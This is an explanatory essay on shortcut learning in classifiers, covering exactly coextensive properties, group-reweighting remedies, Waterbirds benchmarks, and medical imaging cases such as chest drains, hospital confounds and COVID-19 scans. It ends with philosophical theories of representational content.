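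Two properties can also belong to exactly the same actual things, as Quine supposed of having a heart and having kidneys. A program meant to detect creatures with hearts would then make no mistakes on real animals if it detected creatures with kidneys instead. To tell which property it detected, engineers would have to test it on a drawing or simulated scan of an imaginary animal, or study how it works, as Carnap proposed to do with his robot's blueprint. But an overlap like this may last only until someone interferes with it, as when a surgeon removes both of a patient's kidneys and leaves the heart.

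Finally, the overlap can be exact in every possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the example of equilateral and equiangular triangles, which are the same triangles even though the two terms differ in meaning. No triangle could have one property without the other, so two programs that detected them perfectly would agree on every picture. They could differ only in how they reached their answers. One might compare sides and the other angles, which an engineer could discover by reading their code. Marshall (2022) discusses a related argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who used an imaginary machine with two detectors to argue that necessarily equivalent properties can be distinct.

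Because real programs measure imperfectly, a test for equal sides and a test for equal angles can disagree about the same triangle. A triangle with sides of 100, 100 and 102 millimetres has angles of about 59.3, 59.3 and 61.3 degrees. A program that requires the sides to match within one per cent will reject it, while one that requires each angle to be within two degrees of 60 will accept it. Equal sides and equal angles are also equivalent only for triangles, since a rectangle can have equal angles and unequal sides.

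The danger for a designer is that two properties coincide throughout the training data but not in every case that arises in use. A program that has learned the wrong property then looks perfect to its designers even though it will make errors for its users. Partial overlap in the training data leaves some evidence in the labels of which property is intended, and if the properties coincide in every actual case, learning the wrong one causes no errors in practice.

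### A thousand images

Suppose a hospital trains a program on 1,000 images, 500 of which show a condition. Some of those 500 also carry a mark, perhaps a small letter added by a technician, and none of the other 500 do. One possible rule is to answer yes if the image shows the condition, and another is to answer yes if it carries the mark.

| Images | Errors by the condition rule | Errors by the mark rule |
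|---|---|---|
| Training set, 450 of the 500 ill patients marked | 0 | 50 |
| Training set, all 500 marked | 0 | 0 |
| In use, 30 of 100 ill patients marked | 0 | 70 |

With 450 marked images, the mark rule has a training loss of 50/1,000, or 0.05, and the condition rule has a loss of zero. Training therefore favours the condition rule but does not guarantee that the network learns it. A large network can also reach zero loss by memorising the fifty exceptions and labelling them, along with every marked image, as ill. Steinmann and colleagues mention this as one reason very large networks are prone to shortcuts. A test on new images from the same hospital would expose the memorised rule, which would miss about one ill patient in ten.

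When all 500 images carry the mark, both rules fit the examples equally well, as the rules for sickness and red pots did at the nursery. Some collections of COVID-19 chest scans had this structure, because the scans of ill and healthy patients came from different sources. Which rule a network then learns depends on its design and on how easy each property is to detect. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), for instance, proves that in one simple setting the spurious feature dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

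The last row of the table shows the resulting errors. If the hospital uses the program on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill and only 30 of the ill are marked, the mark rule finds 30 ill patients and misses 70. It still classifies 930 of the 1,000 correctly, so its overall accuracy is 93 per cent.

### What balancing the groups can do

Many remedies for spurious correlation divide the training set into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute. With 450 marked images, the hospital has three groups: 450 ill and marked, 50 ill and unmarked, and 500 healthy and unmarked. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains the simplest remedy, *reweighting*, which makes every group count equally however small it is. It does this by dividing the loss on each image by its group's share of the training set. The mark rule gets every image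 wrong in the group of 50 and none wrong in the other two. Its average loss over the groups is

(0 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.33,

compared with 0.05 before. The condition rule still has a loss of zero, so the advantage of learning the condition is now much larger.

Other methods use the same fifty images differently. *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) aims to reduce the highest group loss, which is 1 for the mark rule. *Deep feature reweighting*, the subject of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), trains a network in the usual way, then retrains its last layer on a set with groups of equal size. *Just Train Twice* trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong, so nobody has to label the marks in the training images.

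If all 500 ill patients are marked, the group of ill, unmarked patients is empty, so reweighting has no examples there to give more weight. The two remaining groups are the ill and the healthy, so balancing them only balances the labels. The mark rule makes no errors in either group, which leaves Group DRO no failing group to improve. If its first model classifies every training example correctly, Just Train Twice has no errors to emphasise.

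Experiments on *Waterbirds*, a standard test set, show how much these methods depend on conflict cases. The set consists of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the usual version, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird against the wrong background. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares worst-group accuracy on this version with worst-group accuracy on a version that has no such pictures in training. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it handles worst.

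| Method | With conflict cases (%) | Without conflict cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| Reweighting | 89.3 | 56.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 | 56.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.7 | 48.2 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 84.4 | 79.7 |

Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The second version of the dataset was probably not harder in itself, since the birds were about equally easy to classify in both versions once the backgrounds were removed. Using ordinary training on these images, Liu and colleagues found worst-group accuracy of 85.6 per cent on one version and 83.0 per cent on the other.

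Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, found the same kind of failure after removing the conflict cases from Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0 per cent for ordinary training, 26.5 per cent for Just Train Twice and 47.1 per cent for Group DRO. They called this unsurprising because methods that give more weight to minority examples need some minority examples.

Conflict cases can be hard to use when there are only a few of them. Delzer and Bender compared several methods under conditions meant to resemble medical work, with little data and very few images in the small groups. The validation set, which engineers use to choose between versions of a model, had too few of these images to make the choice reliable. Many of the methods also needed someone to label each image's group. An automated tool for finding the groups worked poorly when they were very unequal in size.

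### Information from outside the labels

Both groups of researchers had more success when they supplied information that the training labels lacked. Lee and colleagues gave one network two outputs, or *heads*. They trained both heads to fit the labelled pictures and to give statistically independent answers on a second, unlabelled collection that did contain conflict cases. One head might then sort by bird and the other by background. The researchers asked for the correct labels of 16 pictures on which the heads disagreed most, and kept the head that did better. Worst-group accuracy rose to 82.4 per cent. In their simpler example of cows on grass and camels on sand, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the heads.

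Liu and colleagues instead gave the word "bird" to CLIP, a model that links images with text, and used its response to steer their own network towards the parts of each picture that showed the bird. This resembles Wittgenstein's remedy of adding the word "number", and likewise works only if something already connects the word with the right part of the picture. On a set of dog photographs, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points when the researchers replaced "dog" with the vaguer "animal".

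A word like "bird" can help separate a bird from its background, but not two properties of the same bird. When two features both fit the word and nobody knows which one determines the label, Liu and colleagues' method uses both, which limits the worst possible error but does not identify the intended feature. For the tuberculosis program, the word "patient" would not help separate illness from treatment, because both are facts about the patient.

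### Spurious without a kind, and a kind that is not spurious

Whether an overlap is exact, whether the wrong property is a natural kind, and whether a correlation is spurious are three separate questions. Delzer and Bender mention a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag is a spurious correlate on almost any definition. It is also a poor candidate for a natural kind, because tagged photographs may share a publisher but the tag supports few predictions about what else they show. If every horse in the training set had a tag and no other picture did, the overlap would be exact, but the tag would still be a poor candidate for a natural kind.

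A classifier can also learn the wrong category from a correlation that is not spurious. Suppose that designers want a program to detect pneumonia, and that every ill patient in the training set happens to have the bacterial form. The program might learn to detect bacterial infection of the lungs, which is a real medical category but not the one the designers meant. Such an infection causes pneumonia, so the correlation is not spurious in the statistical sense. It will hold in new hospitals, and a doctor would look for the infection too. But if 95 of the next 100 pneumonia patients have the bacterial form, the program will find those 95 and miss the five whose pneumonia has another cause.

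Treatment for tuberculosis is harder to classify. The illness leads to the treatment, so their correlation is not due to chance or a third factor, and it is not spurious under a strict reading of the statistical definition. The correlation also holds at similar hospitals. By Bell and Wang's standards, the strongest objection to using it is the harm to undiagnosed patients. The designers could also call it irrelevant, but only because they had decided to look for illness and not treatment.

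Geirhos and colleagues discuss a similar case in ordinary photographs. Many image networks rely more on texture than on shape, and may classify a cat as an elephant if its fur is replaced with elephant skin. Fur texture is a real property of cats and, in most photographs, good evidence that the animal is a cat. The network's mistake is to treat texture as all that makes an animal a cat. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in the models it studies, relying on even a clearly spurious feature can improve performance on data from the same source.

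### Is exact overlap only a limiting case?

Someone might object that exact overlap is just a very strong correlation. As the number of marked patients in the hospital's training set rises from 450 to 500, each additional one removes one of the mark rule's errors, taking them from 50 to 0. The last step removes no more errors than the others, so it seems arbitrary to treat it as the start of a different problem. Steinmann and colleagues would agree that a correlation with a coefficient of one isn't a separate kind of correlation.

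The objection is largely right about how networks behave. A network can memorise a single exception, and if one label in a hundred is wrong, a lone unmarked patient labelled "ill" could easily be a healthy person with the wrong label. So training with one conflict case may give much the same result as training with none. Lee and colleagues varied the proportion of conflict cases in images that each joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. Group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing when there were no conflict cases, and came close to Lee and colleagues' method as the proportion grew.

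It is less convincing about what the labels can establish. If 499 of the 500 ill patients are marked, the group of ill, unmarked patients has one member. The mark rule gets that patient wrong, so its error rate in the group is still 1 and its average loss over the three groups is still about 0.33. If the last patient is marked too, the group is empty and the loss drops to zero. Giving more weight to correctly labelled exceptions requires at least one in the data.

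When two features both match the labels perfectly, the data no longer show which correlation is spurious. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a set of pictures in which every waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land. The label 0 could mean "waterbird" or "water background", and the label 1 could mean "landbird" or "land background". If the designers decided to classify backgrounds instead, they could keep every picture and label, but the bird would become the spurious feature. They would have to choose between the two tasks if they added a picture of a waterbird on land, because its label would be 0 for one task and 1 for the other.

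## Medical images: treatment and hospital mistaken for disease

In a collection of medical images, illness usually becomes linked to another property in one of two ways. The treatment doctors give may be visible in the image, as when a patient with a collapsed lung has a tube in the chest. Or the people who assemble the collection may take most of their ill patients from one hospital and most of their healthy ones from another. Treatment follows illness almost everywhere, so a model that detects treatment may keep scoring well in new hospitals. A model that relies on a link between illness and a particular hospital will probably do worse elsewhere, because that link may exist only in the collection. In most known cases, illness and the other property overlap only partly, but they coincided exactly in some collections of COVID-19 scans.

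Studies of these models usually report the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. An *external test* uses data from a source that supplied no training data.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. On an X-ray, the edge of the collapsed lung may be only a faint line. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on later X-rays.

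The best-known study of the problem is Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains, then checked every collapsed-lung image in the test set and found a drain in 80 per cent of them. The network's overall AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without.

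The overlap here is partial, since one in five collapsed lungs had no drain, but the network still did much better when there was a drain.

The network misses mostly untreated patients because their X-rays contain fewer signs that point to the label. An X-ray taken after treatment shows the edge of the lung and the tube, which is easier to detect. One taken before treatment shows only the faint edge, so the network tends to give it a lower score. Wherever engineers set the alarm threshold, patients without a tube are more likely to fall below it. Some of them have no tube because nobody has noticed the collapse yet. The network therefore does worst on the patients who most need it, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

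Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a model that relies on common medical practice may do well in tests at other hospitals and still have little clinical use. In an emergency department, for example, such a model might wrongly clear new patients with collapsed lungs because they don't have a chest tube yet.

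### Is it the drain, or are the other images harder?

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the network relied on drains. Doctors may leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, so the undrained lungs could have been harder to recognise. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar gap in a network that detected 98.1 per cent of all hip fractures but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones, a difference that could be explained without anything like a drain.

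In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (2021), Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues separated the two explanations by recording the size of each collapse. They used 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs in a Munich hospital, 760 of whom had a collapsed lung. Drains appeared in 74.9 per cent of the patients with a collapse on one side and in 12.7 per cent of those with no collapse, so the collection contained both kinds of conflict case, collapses without drains and drains without collapses.

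Rueckel and colleagues built one test entirely from conflict cases, pairing undrained patients who had a collapse with drained patients who did not. Their network, Algorithm 1, could not tell the two groups apart, whatever the size of the collapse. When every patient with a collapse had a drain and nobody else did, its AUC reached 0.856. If the undrained images had only been harder to read, Algorithm 1 should still have found the large collapses, so this test is much stronger evidence that it relied on drains than the original gap is. The test isn't perfect, because a drained patient whom a radiologist marked as having no collapse might still have had one too small to see.

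### Outlining the lung

Rueckel and colleagues also tried to fix this problem by training the network to find the edge of the collapsed lung as well as to give a yes-or-no answer. Medical students and radiologists had traced that edge on the training images. An ordinary label marks an image as positive without showing which part of the image makes it so, and the outline adds that information.

In Algorithm 1's training set, 47 per cent of the collapsed-lung images had outlines. Algorithm 2 had outlines for all of them, although it trained on fewer images in total, about 75,000 instead of 112,000. The difference between drained and undrained patients became smaller:

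| Patients with a collapse on one side | Algorithm 1, AUC | Algorithm 2, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |

The gap fell from 0.166 to 0.061. The outlines may not explain the whole drop, because Algorithm 2 was also trained on images that Algorithm 1 was not, including some from the Munich hospital of patients who had drains but no collapse. The remaining gap was clearest for the smallest collapses. The researchers had left some of these out of the training set because they were too small to outline.

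Unlike most remedies for spurious correlation, outlines can be used without knowing what the misleading feature is. An engineer who has never thought about drains can still ask a radiologist to trace a lung, though this takes the radiologist's time. Later developers have kept the approach. For instance, the system tested in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* learned from hand-annotated X-rays, partly to stop it from mistaking drains for collapsed lungs.

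A simpler remedy is to leave out every image with a drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems developed this way, using boxes drawn around the collapses. Both reached AUCs above 0.94. A network can't learn to rely on drains if its training images have none, but it also can't learn from patients with drains, who make up a large share of intensive care patients.

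### A system that did as well without drains

One commercial system, Annalise CXR, seems to have avoided the problem. It had learned to detect 124 findings, including drains. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it on 2,557 cases that three chest radiologists had checked. Seah worked for the company that makes the system, and Oakden-Rayner was a co-author.

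The system's AUC was 0.981 for simple collapses and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form in which the air pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side. The researchers considered a drop of more than 0.05 clinically important, and they ruled out a drop that large among patients without drains. The system did slightly better on tension pneumothorax in patients without drains, which the researchers attributed to the small number of such cases (39).

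Seah and colleagues credited the detailed labels. As circumstantial evidence, they noted that the system's AUC fell most for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four groups they examined without its own label in training. But collapsed lungs are also harder to see when a patient is lying down. A separate label for drains doesn't by itself stop a network from using drains to predict a collapse, and the system was so accurate overall that it may have had little need for them. The test cases also came from the same population as the training data. The study does show that a network can learn from ordinary hospital X-rays, many of them with drains, without failing on untreated patients.

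### Drains in newer models

Many newer medical models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports instead of from yes-or-no labels, but they still tend to detect collapsed lungs better when the patient has a chest drain. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of these models on collapsed lungs. Five did better on patients with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but it had done no better than guessing on collapsed lungs in another part of the study, so this is weak evidence that it doesn't rely on drains.

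In August 2026, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked more closely at one of the six in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained a simple classifier on the features that MedCLIP extracts from X-rays. Its AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This small gap is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the researchers' counts suggest that they compared drained patients only with each other, and did the same for undrained patients. A program that only detected drains would then score about 0.5 in both groups, so MedCLIP's features must contain other information about collapsed lungs. But the small gap does not rule out some reliance on drains.

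The drain labels were also unreliable, and conflict cases are of limited use if they can't be reliably identified. Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, labelled drains in about 3,500 collapsed-lung images by hand. For patients without a collapse, Pedersen and colleagues used labels from a network trained on those annotations. They checked five images themselves and found drains in three that the network had marked as having none. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which also uses drains as a test case, dealt with the same problem by keeping only the images its drain detector was most confident about.

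### Signs that a doctor was worried

Other objects in an image can indicate that a doctor suspected illness, even before any treatment begins. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined how a model that accepts images and text distinguished normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", which included pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Doctors attach heart monitors to patients they are worried about, so the leads are evidence of illness, but they reflect the doctor's judgement rather than the appearance of the lungs.

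Rulers and pen marks beside skin lesions could mislead a program in the same way. A dermatologist is more likely to measure a mole, or circle it in ink, if it looks suspicious. A ruler in a clinic's photograph may therefore predict the label "cancer" fairly well, though doctors also measure moles that turn out to be harmless. A program that learned to respond to rulers would agree with dermatologists about the patients they had already examined. It would be least reliable for someone who photographs a mole at home, before any doctor has looked at it. Engineers could test for this by photographing the same mole with and without a ruler and comparing the program's outputs.

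### Hospitals with different rates of pneumonia

When the misleading property is the hospital, it coincides with the disease because of who supplied the images. Zech and colleagues studied this with chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They kept 3,807 X-rays from a network of Indiana hospitals for an external test. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were often too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also broader and included cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

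The overlap was partial, but it was strong enough for a rule that ignored the images to do well. The rule gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient, and its AUC on the combined test set was 0.861. A short calculation explains the figure. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia images that came from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of the other images that came from the NIH. If the rule compares a random image from each group, it ranks them correctly with probability *ab*. It ties when both come from the same hospital, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*, and a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore

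*ab* + ½[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*] = (*a* + *b*)/2.

In the full collection *a* was about 0.915 and *b* about 0.799, which gives 0.857, close to the measured result.

Zech and colleagues then trained a network on X-rays from both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. Knowing the hospital helps to rank two patients only if they come from different hospitals, so much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart. On images from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

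Pooling the data did no obvious harm in Indiana, where networks trained on only one of the hospitals had lower AUCs (0.725 and 0.756) than the pooled network. The estimates are imprecise because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. It would still have been a mistake to expect an AUC of 0.931 in a new hospital.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left or right, and the markers differed between hospitals. But covering the markers would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

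A program that a single hospital trains for its own use could have the same problem. Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 per cent in the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours, which the researchers learned only when they later looked at the images.

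### Changing only the rates

Even if a network can identify the hospital, a pneumonia detector may not use that information. The hospitals also differed in their patients and labelling methods, and either difference could have lowered the external score. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

They made five training collections, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every collection, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The collections differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each collection, then tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals, in the same proportions, and on the Indiana patients. The third column below gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated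 with the formula above.

| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone, calculated AUC | Network, internal AUC | Network, Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored about the same on internal and external tests. As the rates moved apart in either direction, its internal score rose and its score in Indiana tended to fall. The number of cases and the labelling method stayed the same, so the extra internal accuracy must have come largely from recognizing the hospital.

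It is less certain whether the networks became worse at detecting pneumonia itself. Indiana had few cases, so the plausible range for the lowest score there was wide, from 0.552 to 0.730, and it overlapped the range for the balanced network. The gap between internal and external scores is well established in all four unbalanced collections, but the evidence for a decline in Indiana is only suggestive.

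### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

Many early programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays learned from two collections, one with only patients who had the disease and one with only patients who didn't. Any consistent difference between the collections would therefore have predicted the label perfectly in the training data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation. They took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from a public repository of 408 X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and X-rays of patients without it from ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on these images did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

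DeGrave and colleagues checked some other reasons a network might do worse elsewhere. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning misleading details, had the same problem. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check mattered because X-rays in published papers may show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

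Choosing similar sources did not solve the problem. The Spanish patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, and the same research team had published both sets of images. But the patients without COVID-19 all came from one hospital, while the others came from several, and the two sets covered different periods. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on internal tests and poorly on external ones.

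DeGrave and colleagues then tested particular features by editing them. They swapped the markers that show left and right between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these swaps had much smaller effects on average. In an X-ray of another patient without COVID-19, moving the shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results from a few selected images show that the features can strongly influence the network, but not how often they determined its answers.

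Some of the misleading features were present in both the American and the Spanish data. For example, patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently, and the difference was similar in the two datasets. Other networks could identify a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, in images from both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at every hospital, a network could use sex to raise its score on external data. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They had measured the half that disappeared on external data, but not how much of the remaining half came from misleading features shared by both datasets.

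Training a network to ignore the source of an image, a common remedy, also fails when every ill patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from the other. To remove all information about the source, the network must also remove all information about the illness.

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed how much it can help to train on better data. They compared a network trained on COVIDx, a public dataset compiled from many sources, with one trained on images from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan. The Henry Ford patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months.

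| Training data | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Spain | Several US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who had only the internal scores would have chosen the wrong network. Zhang and colleagues also detected the problem without training a COVID-19 classifier. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, divided them at random into two groups, and altered the sharpness of one group. Nobody in either group was ill, so a network that learned to separate the groups could only have learned to detect sharpness. Yet on COVIDx, this network separated patients with COVID-19 from the others with an AUC of 0.84. A second network, trained to detect contrast, reached 0.81. On the three external datasets, both scored close to 0.5.

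### Pathology models that encode the medical centre

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories use different stains, procedures and scanners, so images differ slightly between medical centres. Several groups have trained large *pathology foundation models* on such images without diagnostic labels. A foundation model turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which other developers use to train classifiers for particular diseases. A model that gives two images similar embeddings treats them as alike.

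De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked whether ten of these models grouped images mainly by cancer type or by medical centre. They used 2,000 small images of five types of cancer from five centres. The overlap was partial, since every centre supplied at least three types of cancer. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, and they defined the *robustness index* as

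R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all the images. If an average image has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75. Some neighbours count in both totals. An index above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the centre on which images the model treats as alike.

Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3 per cent accuracy, but the type of cancer with only 83.0 per cent.

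As with Zech and colleagues' hospital detector, the presence of this information does not prove that a diagnosis depends on it. De Jong and colleagues looked for evidence in the errors of a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When the classifier chose the wrong cancer type, they checked which centres the neighbours responsible for the error had come from. By chance, one in five of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones did.

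Embeddings can also carry information about individual slides. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, used nine prostate slides, each from a different patient. Classifiers identified the slide a piece of tissue came from with 81 to 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent by chance. They graded tissue much less accurately on new slides than on slides that had supplied some of the training images. But HistoEncoder's embeddings gave the highest accuracy both for identifying the slide and for grading new slides, so a model can encode a misleading property strongly and still encode the intended one well. The danger is greatest when a developer's labels coincide with the centre the slides came from.

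### Repairs in 2026

Earlier attempts to fix the problem adjusted the colours of the images or corrected the embeddings afterwards. Ebbert and Della Corte report that another group combined the two methods on 20 foundation models and still found that performance dropped between centres.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues gave ten models further training to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. They measured the results with a later version of the robustness index, which is calculated from neighbours that share either the tissue class or the centre but not both. This version runs from 0 to 1, so its values are not comparable with the 1.2 above. All ten models improved, and their average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81.

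The most persuasive part of the study used lymph-node tissue from five Dutch centres that had supplied no images for the extra training. An algorithm grouped Phikon-v2's embeddings, and the groups were scored on how well they matched the centres and the presence of cancer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before the extra training, the scores were 0.46 for the centres and 0.00 for cancer. Afterwards, they were 0.01 and 0.67. Most of the models also improved on standard tests of usefulness, so they apparently lost little biological information along with the information about the centre.

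In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, published in the same month, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found a weakness in the index. It leaves out the many images that have no close neighbours of the kinds it compares. On the Dutch data, it used fewer than half of the images for every model they tested, and different models left out different images.

Their replacement scores each image by comparing its distance from the nearest tissue of the same class at other centres with its distance from the nearest tissue of a different class at its own centre. The score is positive if the tissue of the same class is closer. Grisi and colleagues applied it to 20 foundation models, without Filiot and colleagues' extra training. Thirteen had a positive median on the Dutch data, and models with higher medians tended to lose less accuracy when researchers gave a classifier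 a misleading link between centre and label. But all 20 models placed some images closer to tissue of a different class from the same centre. Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, did this with about one image in eight.

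## What makes it true that a model tracks one property and not the other

When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on two chest X-rays, their network's answers changed. One could conclude that the network was a marker detector, or that it was a poor COVID-19 detector misled by the markers. Both descriptions fit every answer the network gave, but only the second makes any of those answers a mistake, because a marker detector that responds to a marker is working properly.

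Philosophers ask the same question about brains. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a *representation*, roughly, as a state inside a biological or artificial agent that stands in for something else, such as part of the agent's surroundings. The state's *content* is what it stands for. A theory of content has to explain why a state has one content and not another, and many philosophers want to explain this without appealing to an interpreter who already knows what the state means.

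### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. The cow has caused the state that horses normally cause. On the simple theory, that state represents "horse, or cow at night", so the observer has made no mistake. The same reasoning turns every other apparent error into a correct answer, so the nursery's program would be right even when it labeled a healthy plant in a red pot as sick. Following Jerry Fodor, philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is a list of alternatives joined by "or".

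*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, applies the problem to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers often look for a pattern of activity that occurs if and only if the input contains a horse. But if the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, the pattern that represents horses will fail this test. Researchers may then conclude that the pattern has several meanings, when it only means "horse" and the network is sometimes wrong.

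### The frog and the bacteria

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild these things are often flies, so the habit feeds the frog, but the frog will also snap at a metal pellet. Some state in the frog's brain connects the sight of the pellet with the movement of the tongue. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if that state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

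According to *teleosemantic* theories, what a state represents depends on its function. On the usual version, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that explains why the type survived. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping kept the animals that had them alive, and a failing heart still has that function. A state could likewise have the function of indicating flies and sometimes fail at it. This excludes pellets from the content, since catching pellets never helped a frog, but it doesn't exclude small, dark, moving things. Fodor argued that if flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together where frogs evolve, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other.

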